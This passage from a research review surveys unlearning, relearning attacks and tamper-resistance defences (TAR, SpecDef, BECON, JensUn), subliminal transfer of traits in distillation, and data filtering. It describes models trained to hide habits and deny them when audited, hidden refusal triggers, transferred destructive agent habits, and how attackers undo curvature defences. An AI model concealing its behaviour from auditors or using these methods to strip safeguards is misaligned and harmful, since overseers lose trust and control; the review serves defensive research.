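P is a model's performance on the removed capability after the relearning attack. Suppose an unlearned model scores 90%, a model trained on filtered data scores 30%, and the UNDO model scores 48%. The UNDO model's robustness is then (48 − 90) / (30 − 90), or 0.7.

More damage made the models more robust but also took more training to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with computation, and even an α of 0.2 helped. For arithmetic, the gains became meaningful only at about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. Because that is still a large share, UNDO makes the most sense for developers who already plan to distil a model for other reasons. It also needs far less labelling, since the unlearning step used labels for only 0.01%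 of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The results on WMDP are weaker. The researchers used Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model from Google, with α = 0.25 and β = 0, which means they shrank every weight to three quarters of its value and added no noise. UNDO slowed relearning of both the biology and the computer security material across seven kinds of relearning attack. But the models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and competing methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. The researchers suspect they trained too little, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining used. Their best evidence therefore concerns broad skills in small models rather than hazardous facts in a model that people use.

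### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) described subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data that seems unrelated to the trait. In their best-known example, they instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to prefer owls (summarised in *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026). The effect did not appear when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

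Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that teacher and student start from. A simplified version of the argument uses a base model with weights θ₀. One small training step, Δ, makes it like owls, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ. The student starts at θ₀ and takes one step towards the teacher's outputs on unrelated text. Let J describe how the outputs on that text respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, and with a squared-error loss and a step size of η, the student's step is:

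δ ≈ η · JᵀJΔ

The overlap between the two steps is:

Δ · δ ≈ η · |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap between the two models' steps is a square, so it can't be negative, and imitation on any text moves the student either in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. The teacher's step was downhill on the "owl" loss, so a student that moves in the same direction lowers that loss too. If the two models start from different weights, each has a different J, so the overlap is no longer a square and can be positive or negative.

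The argument doesn't establish how large the effect will be. It also applies only to a single small step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the alignment will last through many steps.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether a teacher and student must share starting weights for subliminal learning to occur. They used small models from the Pythia family that differ in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. Teacher models that favoured a particular animal generated number sequences, and the researchers counted how many students trained on those sequences gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

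| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four results were statistically distinguishable from chance, so transfer does not require shared starting weights. But transfer between unrelated models was usually tiny. In OLMo, a second model family, sharing only the starting weights helped no more than sharing only the pretraining corpus, and same-model pairs again showed much more transfer than the others.

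The advantage of same-model pairs disappeared when students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead of the numbers it generated. However, those probabilities can reveal a trait directly. A teacher that has a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many contexts, and the student learns from that probability even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, transfer fell sharply between copies of one model and almost vanished from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one.

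### Skills and benchmark knowledge

A liking for owls is very different from knowledge of virology, so Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a student could acquire a skill it had never had. They randomly generated a small neural network with 420 parameters and trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict its outputs. No pretraining data could have included this function. The teacher then wrote continuations of word lists and answers to everyday instructions, and the researchers removed anything with digits or words related to the task.

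A student that shared the teacher's base model and trained on the teacher's token probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula fitted to the real examples. The student's result reflected new learning. A student trained only on the teacher's sampled text explained none of the variation, though it did learn to answer with four whole numbers.

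Sampled text was enough to improve a skill the model already had. A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. A student from a different model family gained nothing. Sampled text could also teach a new behavior. In a third experiment, a student learned a hidden rule from sampled numbers, once the researchers used 50 times as many. The rule was to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Sampled text may carry less information per example.

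These skills also count against the popular explanation that the student mostly learns a single direction in its activations, much like the refusal direction (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*). When Dubiński and colleagues trained such a direction specifically for letter counting, it reached only 48.8% and failed on every count higher than those in its training data.

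Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, come closest to testing whether knowledge passes from teacher to student. They trained teachers on two multiple-choice science benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and the harder GPQA, and then trained students on the teachers' number sequences or answers to general questions. For one student, Qwen3-0.6B, they also used a clean teacher that had not trained on the benchmark. The table shows this student's accuracy after training on sampled text.

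| Benchmark and training data | Before | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, numbers | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, general answers | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| GPQA, numbers | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, general answers | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |

The paper concludes that benchmark knowledge can pass through unrelated data such as number sequences. The ARC results support some kind of transfer to this student, although the Gemma students, which had less room to improve, hardly changed. But the ARC teacher trained on questions that weren't in the test, so it had no test answers to pass on. The student may have become better at multiple-choice science questions in general, or just at answering in the right format.

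The GPQA teacher did train on test questions, so GPQA is the better test of whether particular answers can pass from teacher to student, but its results are much weaker. The student's score differed by three questions out of 198 depending on which teacher's number sequences it trained on. The student also started close to the 25% it would get by guessing, and most of the experiments used a single training run. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a finding by Behrens and Zdeborová that might be further evidence: distillation can pass on information about memorised examples the student never saw.

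Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a secret trigger. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text refused 1.7% of triggered requests on average, no more than the original models. Students trained on the teachers' token probabilities refused 20.5% on average and 85.5% in the strongest case. Training a teacher to refuse triggered requests changes little in the text it writes without the trigger, but it can still change the token probabilities.

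### Unsafe habits and weakened refusal

The consequences are clearer when the student picks up unsafe behaviour. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama model to delete files and accounts when milder options were available. This teacher then wrote plans for tasks that required no deletion, and the researchers discarded every plan that mentioned deletion. They trained a fresh copy of the original Llama model on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, this student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

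Part of that rise came from the teacher's planning style rather than a preference for deletion. The teacher wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and a student that copies this style will sometimes act destructively because it doesn't investigate first. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a control teacher on the same tasks, with a reversible action in place of each destructive one. They also built a simulated environment where agents could investigate before acting. In that environment, the destructive teacher's student took a destructive action first in 24.9% of cases, compared with 4.9% for the control teacher's student.

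Individual training runs varied widely around the averages, with rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% in the three runs of the first test. The filter may also have contributed to the transfer. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the control's, so the student could have learned something from which tasks remained. The filter removed fewer of the larger models' plans, and those models still passed on the habit, so the transfer did not require heavy filtering.

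König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied refusal itself. They weakened two chat models' refusals by suppressing the refusal direction to different degrees, had them answer harmless prompts, and trained ordinary copies of the same models on the answers. They then computed the share of the damage that reached the student:

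τ = (student's harmful rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate)

The control student trained on the normal teacher's answers to the same prompts. It gave harmful responses to 2% of test requests with Llama-2-7B and 6% with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Suppression | Llama teacher | Llama student | τ | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (0.15) | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
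| Strong (0.20) | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest (0.25) | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Harmless fine-tuning alone can't explain these rates, since the control students stayed safe. The students picked up the teacher's willingness to comply, but it is harder to say whether the transfer was hidden. A model with weakened refusal may write in a noticeably more eager tone, and the study has no control that disturbs the teacher's activations in a random direction.

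### Students that reveal their teachers' secrets

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) studied teacher models that have learned to withhold knowledge. They wanted a way to investigate a model that might be hiding bad intentions. If a student picks up the intentions but not how to hide them, an auditor could question the student instead of the teacher.

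Prasanna and colleagues used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B as teachers, each with a hidden habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Other researchers had built these models for a test suite called AuditBench and trained them to deny the habit when asked. Prasanna's team collected the teachers' answers to everyday prompts and trained the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B to match the teachers' token probabilities. They then asked teachers and students questions such as what made them different from other AI assistants, under three system prompts.

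| System prompt | Teachers that admitted the habit | Students that admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona | 4% | 16% |
| Encourages honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asks directly | 22% | 65% |

These are average confession rates, with each student's rate taken from the point in training where it confessed most. For some habits, confessions rose and then fell during training, perhaps because the student learned the habit before it learned to conceal it. A student whose teacher had no hidden habit almost never "confessed" to 12 of the 14 habits, so distillation did not simply make models confess to habits they didn't have.

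Visible examples of the habits don't seem to explain the result. In a separate run on sampled text, removing every answer that showed the habit did not significantly change how often students reported having it. One teacher grew peppier over the course of a conversation, which can't show in the single answers used for training, but its students described this habit in more than 80% of their answers to the direct questions.

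The result depended on both the student and the teacher. A smaller student, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data but admitted the habits only 18% of the time when asked directly. Teachers that had learned concealment by another method, KTO, almost never admitted theirs, and their students did so only 7% of the time. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that those teachers had lost much of their awareness of their own habits.

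The second half of the paper covers the opposite goal, which is to train a student that gains the teacher's abilities but not its hidden traits. A Llama student learned mathematics from a stronger Qwen teacher that had been told to love a particular animal. Training 16 times on 1,000 examples, instead of once on 16,000, cut the student's preference for that animal from 34% to 2% without reducing its gains in mathematics. Telling the student during training that it loved the animal, then dropping the instruction afterwards, also worked, but only if the instruction named the trait precisely. The student still learned mathematics because the training data explicitly contained the solutions. So even if a developer blocked hidden transfer, students could still learn from a safeguarded model's harmless science answers.

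### Secrets and refused knowledge

Like the AuditBench teachers, a refusal-trained model may have knowledge it was trained to withhold. If students generally pick up a teacher's knowledge faster than its tendency to withhold it, training on a refusing model's harmless answers could produce a student that reveals what the teacher withholds.

The comparison fails in three ways. First, the ordinary Llama model did not have the hidden habit, so it could acquire it from the teacher. A student with the same base as a refusing teacher already has the same pretrained knowledge, and a student with a different base would probably receive much less of it. Second, the secrets were about the models' own behaviour. A student that has picked up a habit may be able to describe it in a sentence, whereas a laboratory method consists of many exact details that have no obvious influence on how a model answers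 everyday questions. Third, the Llama student had never learned to conceal the habit, but most chat models would start distillation already trained to refuse.

König's results suggest that a teacher whose refusals have failed can weaken a student's refusals too, even if every answer in the training data looks safe. This seems a more immediate worry than a student acquiring specific hazardous facts from a teacher's refusals or unrelated answers, which no experiment described here shows.

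### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to, because a student can regain a capability without receiving it from a teacher. The bilingual model that copied the oracle relearned Korean quickly because it had never lost the language. The remaining question is why so little of a suppressed capability reaches a new student, when preferences, habits and some skills do pass between copies of a model.

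The most direct evidence concerns the effect of the student's starting weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues gave a new model and a previously trained one the same teacher and targets, and only the previously trained one relearned quickly. In the hidden-transfer studies, switching to a different base model usually weakened or ended transfer. A model may also need some training before it can pick up hidden traits. Tang and colleagues found that, when trained on token probabilities, a Pythia model 2,000 steps into pretraining picked up almost nothing from teachers at later stages, but one at 4,000 steps could pick up traits from them. Distillation itself trains a new student, so this can't rule out hidden transfer late in a long distillation.

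Whether a student trains on token probabilities or sampled text clearly affects how much passes from the teacher, but this difference doesn't explain the conflicting results. Lee and Foote's student models trained on token probabilities, which carry more information than sampled text, and still did not acquire the capability that had been removed from the teacher.

How thoroughly the teacher has unlearned a capability may matter as much as the weights, but the evidence is indirect. The owl-loving and file-deleting teachers had active traits that could affect everything they wrote. A teacher that has unlearned a capability well no longer shows it even on text about the subject, and may leave little trace of it elsewhere. The poor result with RMU on arithmetic fits this explanation, but that teacher was also worse at the tasks it was supposed to keep.

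| | Student shares the teacher's base model | Student does not |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher shows the trait or skill | Often passes, even through unrelated data | Usually passes weakly or not at all |
| Teacher has unlearned it | Untested where the student never had the capability | New student relearns slowly, often almost like a model that never had it |

An experiment on the untested combination would separate the two explanations. Researchers could teach a model the function computed by a randomly generated network, make the model unlearn it, and then distil the model on unrelated text into the original base model, which never knew the function. If the student then learned the function faster than an untouched copy of the base model, suppressed knowledge would have passed from teacher to student. If it learned no faster, but a student distilled from the same teacher before unlearning did,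 unlearning would have stopped the transfer even between models that started from the same weights.

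## Methods for making removal last

UNDO makes relearning slower by distilling an unlearned model into a damaged copy of itself, but it needs a large share of the compute used in a new pretraining run. Most developers would prefer a method they can apply to a finished model in a few hours. Several groups now offer one, but their claims are hard to compare because they tested their methods by trying to bring the knowledge back in very different ways.

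### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training tries to make it hard for further training to restore knowledge the developer withheld. The best-known version, TAR (tampering attack resistance), simulates attacks during safety training. The developer fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful data, measures how much of the knowledge the copy recovers, and adjusts the real model so that the next copy recovers less.

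Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ran the same relearning test on TAR and eight other methods. They used models that other groups had published, so that they wouldn't blame a method for a poor reimplementation. They trained each model on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested it on 255 others. Training stopped when accuracy passed 60%, when the model broke down, or after 510 updates.

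The researchers repeated this at five learning rates. At lower rates, training never reached the target in the time allowed, and at higher rates it broke the models. The table gives accuracy at the end of training and the average number of updates for four of the methods and for Llama-3.1-8B without unlearning. ELM is another unlearning method, designed to erase a concept from a model.

| Model | Start | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00003 |
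|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 | 60.9% after 126 | 61.8% after 66 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 | 62.5% after 40 | 65.1% after 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 | 61.3% after 66 | 63.1% after 46 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% after 120 | 63.5% after 33 | 67.1% after 20 |
| No unlearning | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 | 65.1% after 30 | 60.9% after 10 |

TAR's score barely changed over 510 updates at the lowest learning rate, but TAR failed after 126 updates at five times that rate. The other methods also failed, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that none of the methods prevents relearning when tests cover a wide enough range of learning rates. A claim of robustness based on one learning rate is therefore hard to interpret.

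Even the original model did not reach the 60% target until it had trained on the questions, so reaching it takes more than recovering removed knowledge. Deeb and Roger had removed overlapping WMDP questions before running their own test. Rosati's group used 1,275 biology questions without removing overlaps, so some of the training questions probably gave away answers to the test questions. This makes the scores poor evidence of what the weights had kept. They are still good evidence about the safeguards, because someone who wants a model that answers such questions doesn't care whether it remembered the answers or learned them in training.

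### Convergence-rate control

Rosati and colleagues explain why some models relearn slowly by curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If the largest curvature is L, gradient descent needs a learning rate below about 2/L, or each update overshoots by more than the last. Suppose the curvature is 1,000,000 in one direction and 1 in another, and the change needed for relearning lies in the flatter direction. The learning rate has to stay below 0.000002. At that rate, each update covers about two millionths of the remaining distance, so covering half of it takes roughly 350,000 updates.

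A developer who could raise the curvature without changing the model's answers would make later training very slow. The researchers' method, SpecDef (short for spectral deformation), does this by splitting a layer in two. It starts from the singular values of a weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest of them by a factor α and inserts a new layer that shrinks them again:

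W = C · W′, where W = U Σ Vᵀ, W′ = U Σ′ Vᵀ and C = U Σ (Σ′)⁻¹ Uᵀ

Here Σ holds the original singular values and Σ′ the enlarged ones. If the matrices were single numbers, a layer that multiplies its input by 2 would become two layers, one that multiplies by 2,000,000 and one that multiplies by 0.000001. The output would be the same. But if training raised the small factor by 0.00001, the pair would multiply its input by 22.

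The researchers applied SpecDef to the ELM model by multiplying the 25 largest singular values in each of five layers by 10,000. Fine-tuning then broke the model after about ten updates at every learning rate. They count this as a success because a broken model is useless to someone seeking hazardous answers. Optimisers that adapt to curvature did not overcome the defence when the multiplier was high enough. Even a multiplier of a billion changed the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks by no more than a point before fine-tuning.

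SpecDef doesn't remove any knowledge, however. It leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so a prompt that gets a forgotten fact out of the unlearned model should still work. SpecDef worked about as well on a Llama model that had not unlearned anything. It also blocks harmless as well as harmful training, which Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation. It would therefore prevent benign relearning only by preventing customers from fine-tuning the model at all.

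A multiplier that is too small can backfire. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on openly harmful answers at the lowest learning rate, the model without SpecDef passed 60% on their measure of harmfulness after 293 updates. With a multiplier of 1,000, the average run ended after 33 updates at 67%, though at least one run broke the model. Even a multiplier of 10,000, which had been enough to protect the biology knowledge, gave an average of 62% at this learning rate. Only a multiplier of a million broke the model in every run at every learning rate.

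The main limit is that anyone who has the weights can undo the change. The crudest way is to multiply the two layers back together. Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker can always spread a large singular value over several layers. If M is the largest singular value in a network with n layers, adding at most (k − 1) · n more layers reduces it to:

M^(1/k)

An attacker can replace a stretch of 1,000,000 with three successive stretches of 100. In an experiment with one protected layer, two added layers were enough to defeat a multiplier of a million, and three were enough for a billion. When SpecDef covered nearly all of a small model, undoing it made the model four to ten times larger, depending on the multiplier. An attack therefore takes more resources, but only in proportion to the size of the model.

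The proof also applies to any other defence that slows convergence by raising curvature without limit. Under standard assumptions about the network, this requires large weight matrices, which leave the defence open to the same attack as SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend using such defences to prevent accidental loss of safeguards, but not to stop a capable adversary.

### Model immunisation

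Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, object to part of the reasoning behind curvature-based defences. The usual argument depends on the condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest, and on a bound for the distance d between the current weights and the best ones after t updates:

dₜ² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · d₀²

When κ is large, the right-hand side falls slowly, but it is only an upper bound, so the true distance may fall much faster. Nguyen and colleagues also derive a lower bound, which depends on the size of the gradient. If the harmful loss is steep where training begins, a model can make quick progress despite a large κ.

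Their method, BECON, therefore also tries to put the model on a plateau, where a small step towards harmful behaviour achieves little. It measures the slope by taking such a step and seeing how far the harmful loss drops:

L_plateau = L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − ρ · g / |g|) ≈ ρ · |g|

Here g is the gradient of the harmful loss and ρ is the length of the step. BECON adds this to the ordinary safety-training loss, along with terms that increase the condition number. (In practice it gives more weight to the examples that the step affects most.)

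An experiment with a customer's dataset supports the argument. Of the 1,000 examples, a fifth were harmful and the rest were grade-school mathematics. After fine-tuning on them, an ordinarily safety-trained Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 23.9% of test requests. BECON's curvature terms alone reduced this to 20.1%, its plateau term alone to 10.4%, and the two together to 3.7%. When the dataset contained no harmful examples, the rate was about 2% with or without BECON, so the experiment doesn't show whether BECON protects refusals from harmless data that does weaken them.

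For unlearning, the researchers added BECON's terms to NPO and applied NPO with and without them to WMDP's biology material. They report unlearning effectiveness, which is one minus accuracy, and the figures here are converted to accuracy. After three epochs (passes through the relearning data), accuracy had risen from 26% to 51% with NPO alone, but with BECON it stayed at 26%, close to guessing. With 60 relearning samples, accuracy was 63% with NPO alone and 36% with BECON.

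This is a clear improvement over NPO, but the test was mild. It used one learning rate, 0.00001, and no other defence for comparison. Sixty samples give only 15 updates per epoch, while TAR withstood 510 updates at a learning rate favourable to it.

In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues varied the learning rate while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on harmful answers only. The share of harmful responses stayed at 1% at a learning rate of 0.00001, then rose to 34% at 0.00005 and 55% at 0.0005. It also rose with more training, from 1% after five epochs to 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. In the hardest settings, BECON was about as weak as TAR. The researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

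These learning rates don't carry over directly to the unlearning test, because the models differed and the sweep used LoRA, which usually needs higher rates. Even so, the method protected refusals at one learning rate but not at five times that rate, so it needs the same sweep for relearning before anyone can rely on it there.

### Unlearning That Lasts

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, make a stronger claim, that forgetting can be "almost irreversible". Their method, JensUn, trains a model to answer the forget-set questions with "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the real answer. On the retain set, it trains the model to keep its original predictions. Both parts use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their midpoint M:

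JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ · (P + Q)

The choice affects how hard training pushes at the start. If q is the probability that the model gives to the next token of "No idea", the total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is:

KL: 2 · (1 − q)

JSD: q · (1 − q) · log((1 + q) / q)

At the start of training, q is tiny. At q = 0.01, the KL gradient is 1.98 and the JSD gradient is about 0.05. The retain term has no gradient yet because the model still matches its original predictions. KL training therefore makes large changes before the retain term can counteract them, which lowers the quality of the model's answers. JSD training makes smaller changes at first, so the retain term can take effect before they become large. Developers can also continue unlearning for longer without severely damaging the model.

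Yoon and colleagues would probably class JensUn as safety training, since it teaches a stock reply, and in their experiments "I don't know" training was the easiest to reverse. JensUn did much better in tests by Singh and colleagues, who used it to make Llama-3.2-3B forget the answers to 100 questions about five niche historical topics, such as the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated dataset or on the retain set. Before unlearning, the model knew 76% of the answers. The table shows accuracy when unlearning ran for 400 updates. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set.

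| Method | After unlearning | After unrelated data | After retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Training on the retain set restored 18% of what RMU had removed and 3% of what JensUn had removed, so for that data Singh and colleagues are fair to call JensUn the only method that resists relearning. Training on unrelated data restored little with either method, 5% for RMU and 3% for JensUn, but RMU had left more of the answers in place to begin with. The length of the unlearning run also mattered, since training on the retain set brought JensUn back to 23% when it had run for 200 updates instead of 400.

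The hardest test resembled Deeb and Roger's. The researchers retrained the model on the forgotten questions from two topics and tested it on the other three. Accuracy on those three reached 5% after 200 updates and 15% after 1,000, so some answers had probably survived. How many is unclear, because a fact counts as known if the model gets it right in any of several rewordings, and there is no control model to show how often a lucky guess would succeed.

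A hundred historical facts are also easier to remove than hazardous biology, because the developer knows every question and answer and can train on all of them. Nobody has a complete list of questions and answers for virology, so success here doesn't show that JensUn could remove a whole subject.

### Were the tests equally strong?

| Test | Material | Data for the further training | Most demanding case |
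|---|---|---|---|
| Rosati and colleagues | WMDP biology | Questions like those in the test | 510 updates at each of five learning rates |
| Nguyen and colleagues | WMDP biology | Samples from the forget set | Three epochs, or 60 samples, at one learning rate |
| Singh and colleagues | 100 historical facts | Unrelated data, the retain set or part of the forget set | 1,000 updates on two of the five topics |

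Only Rosati's group tested the removal of hazardous knowledge across a range of learning rates, and every method they tested failed. They didn't test BECON or JensUn, and they left out CIR because it had no published model, so their finding doesn't refute the newer claims. But TAR's results show how good a method can look before it is tested across learning rates, and there is serious doubt about BECON's unlearning result.

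Singh's test is the most informative about harmless later training because it is the only one of the three that fine-tuned unlearned models on harmless data. JensUn passed it convincingly on a small set of facts. These results suggest that careful unlearning can survive ordinary fine-tuning in favourable cases, but that no treatment of a finished model has yet withstood someone who chooses the training settings to defeat it. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) make a model forget computer security by changing how it represents requests, but they acknowledge that this doesn't stop anyone who can fine-tune the model later.

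### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A model can't recover what it never learned, so one method is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove documents about biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag documents and a classifier to judge the flagged ones. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 fine-tuning updates on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The researchers report that this was more than ten times better than existing methods for already trained models, and that they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

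Rosati and colleagues included one of these models in their sweep. At a learning rate of 0.00001, its accuracy rose only from 40.8% to 47.6% in 510 updates, while the unlearned models passed 60% within about 70. At 0.00003, the highest rate, it passed 60% after 126 updates. TAR, the slowest of the four unlearned models in the table, took 66 updates.

The filtered model was therefore the most resistant of the earlier defences in that test, but 126 updates is far fewer than 10,000. The training data probably explain much of the difference. O'Brien's group fine-tuned on documents, while Rosati's group used exam questions that overlapped with the test. A model with little knowledge to recover could still improve by learning the shared facts or how the questions tend to be written. The filtered model also started well above the 25% it would get by guessing, so it must already have been able to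 answer some questions using general biology, clues in the wording or documents that the filter missed. The two groups' models differed in design too, so their update counts are only roughly comparable.

A model trained on filtered data mostly has to learn the missing knowledge from scratch, so whoever retrains it needs data that contain that knowledge. Harmless data that only resemble the missing documents should restore none of it. This is the strongest argument for filtering as a protection against benign relearning.

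O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when a prompt supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to understand a technical document and answer questions about it. Filtering may be enough for an offline model. For an agent that can search the web, the protection depends on what it can find, and the developer also needs refusal training or restrictions on the search tool.

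Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with a model that already exists. A filter that is too broad removes ordinary biology, and a large model may learn a good deal from the documents missed by one that is too narrow.

Gradient routing is one response to such mistakes. During pretraining, it sends the updates from text about a chosen subject to a separate set of weights, which the developer can later delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version that handles mislabelled documents better. When they removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, relearning it took seven times as many updates as it did after RMU. Rosati's sweep did not include their model because it was not public.

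No experiment described here trained a filtered model on a stronger model's harmless answers. Such an experiment would help settle whether the answers in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiments gave the models facts they lacked or only helped them use facts they had already learned.

### Safe text written from harmful sources

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues reuse harmful documents instead of filtering them out, on the grounds that a model should learn early how to handle dangerous subjects. They had a language model rewrite unsafe web pages as safer text that discusses the subject with context about its history, ethics or risks. They also built RefuseWeb, a collection that turns harmful web content into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. The models train on both during pretraining, along with ordinary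 text.

These measures, combined with filtering and a special marker for unsafe text, lowered the rate of successful attacks on standard safety benchmarks from 38.8% to 8.4% without harming performance on general tasks. The benchmarks measure whether models comply with harmful requests, so they can't show whether these models knew less about the dangerous subjects than models trained on the original pages.

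The safe text could still contain some of the knowledge it is meant to withhold, and the rewritten pages are the more obvious risk. A page about a poisoning, rewritten as a lesson about laboratory safety, may still name the substance, explain how it harms the body and mention what went wrong. Much of that is public knowledge, and a good rewrite would leave out quantities and procedures. But the result is closer to a safe completion than to a flat refusal, and a very large collection of such pages could convey a lot about a subject even if each page is harmless.

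RefuseWeb may teach the model to predict the user's words as well as the assistant's refusals, so it may be less safe than the refusals make it look. Pretraining normally computes the loss on every token, and if RefuseWeb does the same, the prompt is included. Fine-tuning usually leaves the prompt out.

The harm this could do depends on how detailed the questions are. A model learns nothing from "How do I make a poison?", but if a question about why the fifth step of a procedure keeps failing also describes the first four, the model learns those four steps. Questions written from real harmful pages could well include this kind of detail from the source.

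Nobody appears to have measured whether refusals and safe rewrites bring back the withheld details. A test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant fictitious procedures in a set of harmful-looking documents, then pretrain four small models: one on a corpus without the documents, and three on that corpus plus either the original documents, safe rewrites of them, or refusal dialogues about them. If the last two models could pick out the invented details more often than the first, they would have learned them from the safe text. To check whether the users' questions in the dialogues were responsible, researchers could train another model on the dialogues with those questions left out of the loss.

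Until someone does this, a developer who wants a model to lack certain knowledge should treat rewritten pages as a possible source of it. The developer could run the finished rewrites and the user's questions through the same filter as the rest of the pretraining data. The developer could also write the dialogues from a general list of harmful requests, so that no details come from the original documents.

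### Testing after every later stage

An unlearned model's score on forgotten facts can rise sharply after fine-tuning, even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In Singh and colleagues' shorter unlearning run, GradDiff reduced the model's accuracy on these facts to 2%, but fine-tuning on an unrelated dataset raised it to 51%. A developer who tested the model right after unlearning, and not again after fine-tuning, would have reported 2% even though customers would have used a model with accuracy closer to 51%.

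Developers should therefore repeat the tests after every later stage of training, such as instruction training, a mathematics fine-tune or a round of self-distillation, even if the data are all harmless. They should also repeat them after storing the weights at lower precision, although this involves no training. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which this step brought back knowledge after several unlearning methods, but in their own tests it did not do so after JensUn.

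Each round should include a test of willingness and a test of knowledge, because a training stage can change one without changing the other. The knowledge test should also word each question in several ways. Singh and colleagues asked each question in up to 15 ways, some preceded by unrelated questions that the model was free to answer, and counted a fact as forgotten only if every attempt failed. Compared with asking once, this raised measured accuracy by 31% for the original Llama model and by up to 43% for the unlearned ones, so testing with a single wording can make unlearning look much more complete than it is.

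Small changes can add up unnoticed. With 255 questions, the 95% margin of error on a score near 50% is about six points. If five successive stages each restore two points of accuracy, no comparison between neighbouring stages will look significant, even though the model has regained ten points. Developers should therefore compare each new version with both the previous version and the one they tested straight after unlearning.

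One run may not be enough to judge a training stage. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the same harmful fine-tuning three times on a model protected by RepNoise, another tamper-resistance method, changing only the random seed. The rates of harmful responses were 16%, 44% and 37%. A developer who saw only the first run would have thought the defence much stronger than it was.

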